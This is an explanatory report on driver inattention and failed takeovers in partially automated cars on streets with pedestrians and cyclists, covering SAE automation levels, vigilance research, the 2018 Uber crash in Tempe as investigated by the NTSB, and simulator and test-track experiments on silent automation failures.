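# Driver Inattention and Failed Takeovers in Partially Automated Cars on Streets with Pedestrians and Cyclists

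## What the human has to do at Levels 2 and 3, and why city streets make it harder

Cars with partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise or General Motors' Super Cruise, steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, sometimes for hours, but they still depend on a person in the driver's seat. These systems are often used on motorways, where traffic flows one way and nobody walks. Some now also work on ordinary streets, where a mistake by the car or a slow reaction by the person supervising it can kill someone outside the car.

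### Who watches the road and who must respond

The usual terms for driving automation come from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. *J3016* sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that drives itself wherever a person could). The levels differ in who does which part of the driving. Driving includes steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events.

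At Level 2, or partial automation, the car controls both its steering and its speed, but the driver must watch the road and respond to what happens. SAE's public chart, as printed in SAE Update (2022), states that "you must constantly supervise these support features". The person is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals and without steering. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car also does the watching and responding within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions in which engineers designed it to work. The driver may look away but must take over when asked.

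A Level 2 driver has to monitor, while a Level 3 driver only has to be what SAE International calls receptive. SAE compares being receptive to noticing a fire alarm ring without having watched it. In a Level 3 car, the alarm is the takeover request, a signal to resume driving. Receptivity also covers breakdowns that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre, even if the car issues no request.

Level 3 drivers also get much more notice than Level 2 drivers. According to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the technically equivalent text that SAE publishes with the standards body ISO, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after a takeover request. If the driver never responds, some cars will brake to a stop in their lane. A Level 2 driver must take over the whole task immediately whenever the situation requires it.

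A Level 2 driver may also get no warning. SAE International does not count a brief lapse as a system failure if it stems from the inherent limits of a Level 2 design, so a car that drives on towards a pedestrian may be working as defined. This is a silent failure, in which the automation does not respond to a hazard and gives no sign of it. Apart from the driver's attention, the main safeguard is automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes when a collision is imminent, whether or not the automation is on. SAE leaves it outside the levels because it acts only for a moment.

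Engineers, including SAE's, use "disengagement" to mean the automation switching off, while psychologists use it to mean a person's attention drifting away. It is clearer to call the first "system deactivation", whatever the reason for it, and to reserve "driver disengagement" for when the driver's eyes, hands or mind leave the driving task. Either can happen without the other. An attentive driver may deactivate the system by touching the brake, and a driver may watch a video while the automation runs normally. The second case is roughly what happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road.

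SAE International assigns these roles based on the system's design and the instructions to the user, regardless of how well people perform them. A Level 2 driver who falls asleep is still classified as the driver. The levels describe what designers expect of people, and SAE calls them descriptive rather than normative. Researchers have to test by experiment whether people can meet those expectations.

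### Why supervising is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the core problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before any of these cars existed. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers who consider the human operator unreliable try to remove the operator, but still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard tasks, and they arise when something has already gone wrong and the operator's manual skill has faded from lack of use.

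Knowledge of the current situation fades faster than skill. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to act at once, without that preparation, has little information to go on. A driver who looks up from a phone can still steer but does not know that a cyclist has been riding alongside for the past ten seconds.

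A person cannot follow a computer's decisions as fast as the computer makes them, so a human supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A driver therefore often cannot tell whether the automation has detected a pedestrian until the car slows down or fails to.

People get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the **vigilance decrement**. Bainbridge, citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth's work of 1950, put the limit at about half an hour for a display on which very little happens, even for a highly motivated observer. Watching takes effort, and attention drifts when there is little to see. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies, describes a simulated driving experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers had to tell safely stopped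 vehicles from dangerously stopped ones. With Level 2 automation on, drivers got worse at this as the drive went on, and towards the end they increasingly reported hazards that were not there. In manual driving, such false alarms became rarer over the drive.

**Automation complacency** is reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), trace it to competition for attention. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one. On this account, even a diligent driver can become complacent, because people attend to what seems to need attention, and a car that has held its lane for months does not seem to need it.

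Passive fatigue is tiredness caused by having too little to do. Manual driving requires constant small corrections, each with immediate feedback. Without them, the task becomes monotonous and drivers grow less alert. The effect takes time to build up. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) lists a simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which drivers using Level 2 automation responded more slowly to test signals after 40 minutes, though there was no difference over the drive as a whole. The Department for Transport review reports a study by Ahlström and colleagues on a real Swedish motorway, where automation made drivers sleepier mainly at night, with little or no effect by day. A Dutch road study with sixteen participants, who drove for ten minutes at a time, found no difference in sleepiness. Passive fatigue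 therefore better explains a crash at the end of a long night drive than one on a short trip across town.

The evidence that attention slips because supervising is easier than driving is weak. Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving. Checking on the car seems to replace some of the effort of driving it. But drivers looked away from the road and its hazards more with the automation on, by about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium-sized effect. This is the meta-analysis's most reliable result, because tests found signs of publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive findings) for workload but not for gaze. Drivers also took on more side tasks, such as texting, but that result rested on three simulator samples; the road studies showed no significant increase.

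How well people cope with a failure also depends on how much the automation was doing beforehand. Slides hosted by NASA summarise the conclusion Onnasch and colleagues drew from 18 experiments, that the more a system does, the more it helps while it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails. People's performance after a failure dropped most where automation went from presenting information to choosing the action. People seem to lose track of the situation when they no longer choose the actions themselves. Level 2 automation is well past that point, because it selects and carries out the steering and braking itself.

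Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed by hand after the automation failed, and most used students doing laboratory tasks. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that work of this kind can predict performance in complex systems. According to the slides hosted by NASA, displays that show how the automation is working could reduce the loss. There is good evidence to expect the same trade-off in drivers, but tests in cars have to confirm it.

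### What a street scene adds

Motorways lack most of what makes city streets difficult. On a street, parked vans and stationary buses hide people until they step into the lane, and corners and junctions block the view even when nothing is parked. The time budget, the time between a hazard becoming visible and the collision, may be only a second or two. Attention does not lengthen it, although an attentive driver may slow down beforehand on seeing a bus.

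Pedestrians and cyclists are also hard to predict. A pedestrian can stop, turn back or break into a run within one step, and a cyclist may swerve around an opening car door. Drivers cope by anticipating hazards, such as a child following a ball into the road. They appear to do this less well under automation. In an American simulator study by Ebadi and colleagues, described in the Department for Transport review, drivers anticipated fewer hazards with Level 2 engaged than when driving manually.

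At an unsignalled crossing, a pedestrian often looks at the driver's face to work out who will go first, and the driver nods, waves or lets the car slow down. The SAE and ISO *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* counts signalling and gesturing as parts of driving. At Level 2, however, the person makes the eye contact while the car controls the speed, so a pedestrian may step out in response to a nod that the car has not detected.

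Streets also present several of these problems at once. While a supervising driver watches a child at the kerb, a bicycle may be coming up on the other side, and the driver has to watch both and check whether the car has reacted to either.

The automation errors a driver must watch for can be rare even on a street where traffic events are constant. The activity may still help keep the driver awake, since a busy street is quite unlike Mackworth's nearly empty display. Drivers also seem to adjust to their surroundings. In a German road study cited in the Department for Transport review, trust in the automation rose on rural roads and fell again in town. But drivers do not reliably keep the systems to suitable places. The same review reports research by Kim and colleagues in which people used Level 2 automation on residential streets it was not designed for.

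SAE International's Level 3 examples are mostly freeway features, often for traffic jams, whereas its city-centre examples are at Level 4, where the car does not need a human to take over.

### Stopping distance

The cost of a late response is easy to calculate. A car's stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t is the time until the driver starts to brake, and a is the rate at which the car then slows. The first term is the distance the car covers at full speed before anyone brakes, and the second is the braking itself. Take a as 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and suppose that a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead.

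| Speed | Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed at the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 s | 14 m | 14 m | 28 m | stopped |
| 50 km/h | 2 s | 28 m | 14 m | 42 m | about 46 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 3 s | 42 m | 14 m | 55 m | 50 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 1 s | 8 m | 5 m | 13 m | stopped |
| 30 km/h | 3 s | 25 m | 5 m | 30 m | stopped, barely |

At 50 km/h, a driver who responds in one second stops about two metres short of the pedestrian. A driver who takes two seconds slows by only about 4 km/h before reaching the pedestrian. A driver who takes three seconds gets there at full speed before touching the brake, because the car covers the distance in 2.2 seconds. To avoid the pedestrian, the driver must respond within roughly 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h or 3 seconds at 30 km/h, so the lower speed more than doubles the time a distracted driver has to respond.

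The calculation assumes a dry road and leaves out swerving and automatic emergency braking, either of which might save the pedestrian. It also leaves out a delay specific to supervision, because a driver who sees the pedestrian in good time may still wait to see whether the car will brake. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 14 metres for each second the driver waits.

A Level 3 car cannot rely on a takeover request when someone steps into the road. Even if the car issued the request at that instant, the driver would have only 2.2 seconds by the same numbers, and takeover times measured in Level 3 experiments are often longer. The car has to brake by itself and reserve takeover requests for events it can foresee, such as reaching the end of its operational design domain. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants. She argued that a failure that unfolds within a few seconds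 and without warning requires a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

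## A test car kills a woman walking a bicycle: Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if the software failed. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before, according to WIRED's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

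Unlike a consumer Level 2 car, the test car ran prototype software that did all of the driving, including turns and stops at traffic lights, but only on routes Uber had mapped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the software as intended for Level 4, which needs no human backup. Uber still expected the prototype to make mistakes, so it gave Vasquez what amounted to a Level 2 driver's job.

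### The last six seconds

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's logs and on video from a camera facing the operator. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry, streetlit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median at a point with no crosswalk. The median had brickwork that looked like a path and signs prohibiting crossing.

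| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classed as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | "Other"; assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
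| 2.6 | Bicycle; assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other"; partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle; fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
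| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. The NTSB's companion *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why. The software based its predictions on an object's class and earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. Whenever Herzberg's class changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane.

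Even if the software had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which it never did, that might not have been enough. It did not predict by default that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross. It could predict a crossing only from the person's movement, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, to prevent the prototype's false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

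After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², and by then braking within that limit could not have stopped the car in time. So the car sounded an alert and began planning a gentle slowdown. The usual stopping-distance formula suggests that full braking at the cap from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have prevented most of that reduction.

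The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with the factory system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It often avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at the top of the system's 43 mph range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept the Volvo system on.

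The discarded positions and the one-second delay were faults of one prototype, and we can learn little from them about cars on sale. But Uber's fallback resembles what happens when a Level 2 car fails silently. When the software could do least, the design relied on a person who had about a second left and had received no warning.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the car had been driving itself without a break for the last 19. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. The last look began six seconds before impact and lasted about five.

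Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. She has also said that she was using a work messaging app, according to *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation by Marc Green, who writes about human error and has served as an expert witness. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the evidence that she was watching the show is strong but indirect.

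The NTSB then asked what an attentive driver could have done. It counted from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash point, because drivers in a bend seldom look beyond their own lane. From there, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That limit is conservative, because two seconds before impact the car was still nearly 40 metres away and needed only about 21 metres to stop at the grip police measured on that road.

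The evidence is less clear about how early a driver could have seen Herzberg. She wore dark clothes, and the car's video shows her only in the last two seconds before the crash. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much easier to see there than the video suggests. A police officer driving the Volvo at 5 mph spotted a stand-in from 637 feet, but the officer knew to expect someone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

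### One operator, rarely checked

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other logged the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and replaced the laptop with a tablet. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. WIRED reported that some employees heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost was not a factor.

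The NTSB believed that the second person had backed up the driver and reminded them what their job was. Uber fired two operators after they took photographs while working alone. Both told WIRED that they would not have done so with a colleague beside them.

Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training. Uber's course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, a hazard that its software was not designed to account for. Uber could fire operators for using a phone at the wheel. It could check for phone use with the camera in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The company still caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the rest.

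On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the test cars were being damaged nearly every other day. He urged them to put the second operator back in the cars.

The NTSB found that Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and that it had not recognised the risk of automation complacency or developed effective measures against it.

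These findings bear on consumer cars. Paid staff watched their phones despite a strict rule, and there is little reason to expect better from private owners, who don't have to pass a training course and don't risk losing a job. However, Vasquez's work was duller than most private driving, since she was on roughly her 73rd lap of the same 11-mile loop. Many cars now on sale also sound an alert when the driver looks away for too long, and Uber's test car did not.

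### Who was to blame

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

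Prosecutors pursued only Vasquez. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, who had taken the case over from Maricopa County, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and asked police to investigate the operator further, as Fortune (2019) reported. A charge of negligent homicide followed on 15 September 2020. It carried up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). The prosecution's case was that she had been watching television instead of the road. Her lawyers replied that Uber had ignored known risks and that the grand jury had not heard important evidence, according to Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*

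On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation with no prison term. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal post, explains that the offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg or how much Uber's choices mattered. The law professor Ryan Calo told Marshall, a reporter for WIRED, that a criminal case against the company might have examined what it means to build faulty technology.

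Green thinks the NTSB contradicted itself. The agency accepted in its report that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency, yet it named her lapse as the probable cause and Uber's failures only as contributing ones. Green suspects that investigators pick the human act closest in time to the crash. He cites Holden's review of 27 NTSB accident investigations, in which the agency named a human as the cause in 26. If closeness in time decides the cause, he adds, Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure should count as causes too. He thinks Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the death.

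By law, NTSB investigations do not assign fault, and "probable cause" is not a finding of guilt. But Green points out that most readers will take it as one.

In *Death By Uber 3*, Green makes a strong case that the lapse was predictable. He describes a simulator study by Fu and colleagues in which people supervised a car that braked correctly for every pedestrian until the last trial, when it failed to brake. Most of the supervised cars then hit the pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its disciplinary records showed operators turning to their phones. Google had seen the same problem in 2013, when employees testing its cars typed on their phones and even slept on the motorway. It ended that trial within weeks, according to WIRED.

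That evidence makes it likely that some operators would stop watching, and it puts a heavy responsibility on the company that relied on them. But it does not show that Vasquez was unable to keep watching. Losing attention after half an hour of monotony is different from choosing to stream a television show for a whole trip, against a rule she knew. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction. Green also argues that she could expect the car to ask for help in time, as a Level 3 car should, but Uber's procedures made the operator responsible for handling emergencies.

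Green goes too far in claiming that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". He cites an experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to a car pulling in front of them after about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising automation took about 2.4. If Vasquez had been looking ahead when the car left the curve and had taken 2.4 seconds to respond, she would have braked 1.5 seconds before impact, about 28 metres away, and the car needed 21 metres to stop. If Herzberg became noticeable only in the last two seconds, the same response would have come too late. Whether an attentive operator could have stopped in time therefore depends on how visible Herzberg was, which nobody has settled. Green concedes in *Death By Uber 3* that the odds of avoiding her would have been better with the operator's eyes on the road.

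When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it put two operators in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

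## Experiments in which Level 2 automation fails without warning

Rafaela Vasquez was looking down just before the Tempe crash, so the crash cannot show whether someone watching the road would have acted in time. Researchers test this by having people supervise an automated car that works properly for a while and then drives on towards a hazard without warning.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

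*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments that Volvo Cars ran on a Swedish test track with 106 of its employees, none of whom worked on developing automation. Each person spent about half an hour in a Volvo XC90 that followed another car along an empty rural road at up to 70 km/h. Software written for the tests kept the XC90 in its lane and at a steady distance from the car in front almost without error. Then the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the XC90 would reach it. Drivers could have seen the object earlier, from a bend 14 seconds before reaching it.

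At 70 km/h the car covers 58 metres in three seconds, and stopping under hard braking takes about 27 metres, so drivers had roughly 1.6 seconds to start braking. They could also steer around the object, since there was no other traffic.

In the first experiment, researchers told 30 people that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip but that they should still supervise it. The researchers gave no reminders to watch the road and had the car brake for the object by itself. Every driver looked away for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 looked away for more than eight seconds. One was asleep when the object appeared. Only one person steered before the car braked.

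For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual on their duty to supervise and saw a message whenever they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. The other 60 had half an hour of training, including videos, which explained that the car did not detect objects in the road. All 60 got attention reminders, and half also got a reminder if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

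| Instructions and reminders | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Manual; attention reminders | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training; attention reminders | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training; attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road much better than in the first experiment, but more than a quarter of drivers still crashed. Seven of the nine who crashed in the hands-on-wheel group were holding the wheel at the time or had been in the seconds before. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, but the groups were also too small to rule out a real benefit from holding the wheel. The overall crash rate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 per cent.

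Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the object but wrongly expects the car to deal with it. Once it becomes clear that the car will not, little time is left to act. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver from the group with the manual was about to steer but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving can override what people have learned about a system's limits.

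Experiencing one failure did not prepare all the drivers for the next. For the 16 drivers who had read the manual, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

Trained drivers who looked away were still more likely to crash. Six of the 16 who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the object. Drivers who crashed also rated their trust in the car to handle the situation higher, at 6.2 out of 7 against 3.8 for the others, but they gave these ratings afterwards, which weakens the evidence. Someone who has just hit an object without braking may report high trust to make sense of what happened.

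### When the hazard is a pedestrian

People may react differently to a person stepping off a kerb than to a rubbish bag on a test track. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 drivers on city streets in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person made four nine-minute drives at 30 mph, two manually and two supervising the automation with their hands off the wheel. The researchers told them the car would hold its lane and speed but could not detect or respond to hazards.

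About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road from a side alley or an oncoming car signalled a turn across the driver's path. Half of these events became dangerous. In the other half, the pedestrian stopped just short of the road or the oncoming car waited.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers looked at the dangerous hazards equally early in both modes, but they acted later when the car was driving. The table gives the average time from the moment the event became dangerous to the driver's first braking or steering.

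| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-off Level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels 9 to 14 metres during these delays. Manual drivers were also more likely to brake or steer for pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb. They acted on possible danger, while most drivers supervising the automation waited until the danger was clear. Darkness delayed the first look at pedestrians coming from the left by about half a second, but it did not change the size of automation's effect.

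*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes another simulator experiment with similar results, a Macquarie University study by George Nasser and colleagues in which people covered about six kilometres with or without automation. Those using automation travelled further before reacting to hazards, including a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a sign. They still rated their own awareness higher than the manual drivers rated theirs, so feeling alert is a poor guide to how quickly someone supervising automation will react.

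In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined how often drivers fail to take over at all. They put 48 drivers in Guangzhou through six silent failures each on a simulated city route. Three of the failures involved a pedestrian, who crossed against a red light, emerged from behind an advertising board, or emerged from behind a parked vehicle. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15 per cent. They failed more often at night and when something hid the hazard at first. When they did respond to hidden hazards, they had less time to spare.

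That 15 per cent probably understates how many cars would have hit something. The simulator skipped ahead after any takeover made in time, as if the driver had avoided the hazard, but the average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h a car covers 15 metres in that time and needs 14 to stop, so the later takeovers would have left too little room to brake. Three-quarters of the drivers also had experimental windscreen displays showing what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both. Wang and colleagues linked the displays to better awareness, and through it to more takeovers, so drivers in ordinary cars might do worse. The experiment did not include manual driving for comparison.

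In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, Fu and colleagues (2020) studied how automation's earlier behaviour affects the driver supervising it. Their 48 participants drove through a simulated suburb with automatic braking that missed some hazards, worked perfectly or braked for hazards that were not there. Drivers were more vigilant with the less sensitive braking and coped better with a potentially fatal failure. They did worse the more the car did for them, whichever kind of braking they had. Fu and colleagues call the cars Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor them, which makes the task Level 2 in SAE's terms.

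The result supports Bainbridge's argument that more reliable automation leaves its supervisor less prepared. It suggests that manufacturers cannot assume that drivers will remain as good a backup when the software improves. It does not justify selling cars with less reliable automatic braking, because each additional failure would endanger someone and require the driver to intervene.

There is less evidence on cyclists than on pedestrians. Lee and colleagues included cyclists along their streets, but only stationary ones. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, provide a closer comparison by using a motorcyclist. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated car that overtook slower traffic on a rural road and, in every automated run, steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. The researchers mainly studied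 how much control and responsibility participants felt, and participants could steer but not brake. Results for pedestrians may not apply to cyclists, who often travel alongside a car for some time before their paths cross.

### Not looking, not noticing, or waiting for the car

A driver supervising the automation can fail to protect a pedestrian by looking elsewhere, by looking straight at the pedestrian without registering them, or by noticing the pedestrian but expecting the car to brake. These three failures need different remedies. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can detect the first but will miss the other two.

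An experiment has to record where people look, test whether they noticed the hazard, and record what they did to separate them. None of these experiments does all three well.

Not looking at the road is the easiest explanation for a missed takeover to establish. In the first Volvo experiment, drivers readily looked away when nobody reminded them to watch the road. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Louw and colleagues in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly when the automation stopped keeping the lane without warning. The Guangzhou experiment recorded brain and muscle activity rather than gaze, so its data cannot show how many of its missed takeovers began with a driver looking elsewhere.

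An eye tracker records only where the eyes point, so it is harder to measure whether drivers notice what they look at. When Victor and colleagues asked drivers afterwards, ten of the 21 who had crashed said they had not seen the object until the car in front swerved, although their eyes had been on the road towards it when it was visible from the bend. If they remembered correctly, they missed an early warning.

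A better test is to have people press a button when they spot a hazard, because they do not have to decide whether they or the car should act. Greenlee and colleagues used this method in a 40-minute experiment. Participants supervising the automation got worse at spotting hazards over the drive, but according to Lee and colleagues, overall hazard detection did not differ significantly between Level 2 and manual driving.

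The most likely explanation for most of the delay in Leeds is that drivers waited for the car to respond. They looked at the dangerous hazards equally early in both modes, so the difference must have arisen after the first look. Lee and colleagues suggest that people expected the car to respond even though they had heard that it could not. But the delay might also have come from moving hands and feet back to the controls, and without a hands-on group, the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

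Holding the wheel can make a large difference in some failures. In *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025), the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers holding the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. The Volvo experiment, which is closer to the case of a pedestrian in the road ahead, found no such benefit, possibly because a driver can feel a wheel turning the wrong way but cannot feel a car failing to brake.

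An experiment with 24 drivers provides some further support for expectation mismatch (Kamaraj, 2023). Drivers with high trust in the automation were less likely to brake when it made an error. Their response times fell into two clusters. This would happen if some people act as soon as they see a problem while others wait for the car, though high trust could also lead people to look less.

The experiments by Fu and Nasser and their colleagues show that supervision gets worse with automation, but they don't show which of the three failures is responsible. There is good evidence that attentive drivers sometimes wait for the car to act, but how often they do so in traffic is unknown.

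### How far to trust the numbers

Most of these drivers had reason to expect trouble. Those in Leeds met 24 events in about 36 minutes, and those in Guangzhou practised on a silent failure before the test. George and colleagues warned participants that the automation might cause collisions. People who know a failure is coming watch for it, so these studies probably underestimate how badly drivers respond to the first failure after months without one. The Volvo tests were more realistic in this respect because drivers met only one obstacle.

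The effect of short exposure is less certain. Drivers have little time in half an hour to build trust in the car, which would make the experiments understate the risk. But they also have little time to learn what the car does badly. Owners who have seen their car fail to respond to a parked van may watch it more closely, so the experiments could also overstate the risk. Only observation over weeks can show which effect is larger.

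Simulators and test tracks push the estimated rate of failed takeovers up, because nobody gets hurt. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene, and some remarked that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably do no harm. A researcher was also in the car as a backup driver. Many of these people would surely have braked for a child, so 28 per cent is probably too high for an equally visible pedestrian at the same distance. Volvo's employees may also have trusted a Volvo more than other drivers would.

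The 28 per cent figure is also weak evidence of how much harm automation adds, because the Volvo tests had no manual group. Some people driving manually might also have hit an object that appeared from behind another car three seconds before impact. The delays in Leeds are better evidence because the same people drove in both modes. The measured delays may be slightly too small, since the researchers discarded trials in which they recorded no reaction. But for pedestrians from the left, they lost only eight of 192 trials for any reason, so the effect cannot be large.

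Lee and colleagues cite two more simulator experiments, one by Samuel and colleagues and one by Zangi and colleagues, that found no major difference in hazard perception between Level 2 and manual driving. These results conflict less than they seem to with findings of late braking, because a driver can perceive a hazard in good time and still brake late. They are harder to reconcile with the American study by Ebadi and colleagues, in which drivers supervising the automation anticipated fewer hazards.

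In an experiment described by de Winter and Stanton, people using automation responded quickly to a crossing pedestrian, even while doing a second task, but often failed to react when the fault was that their car was driving slowly. Drivers seem more likely to act on an obvious danger than on a subtle fault. On a real street, this protects a pedestrian who walks out in full view more than one who appears at night or from behind a parked van, the conditions in which the drivers in Guangzhou did worst.

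## Taking over after a warning: Level 3 experiments and products

The drivers in the silent-failure experiments had to notice for themselves that the car was not going to act. In a Level 3 car, the driver can read or watch a film until the car alerts them to take over. How safe this is depends on how long drivers take to resume driving and how much of the scene they understand when they first touch the controls.

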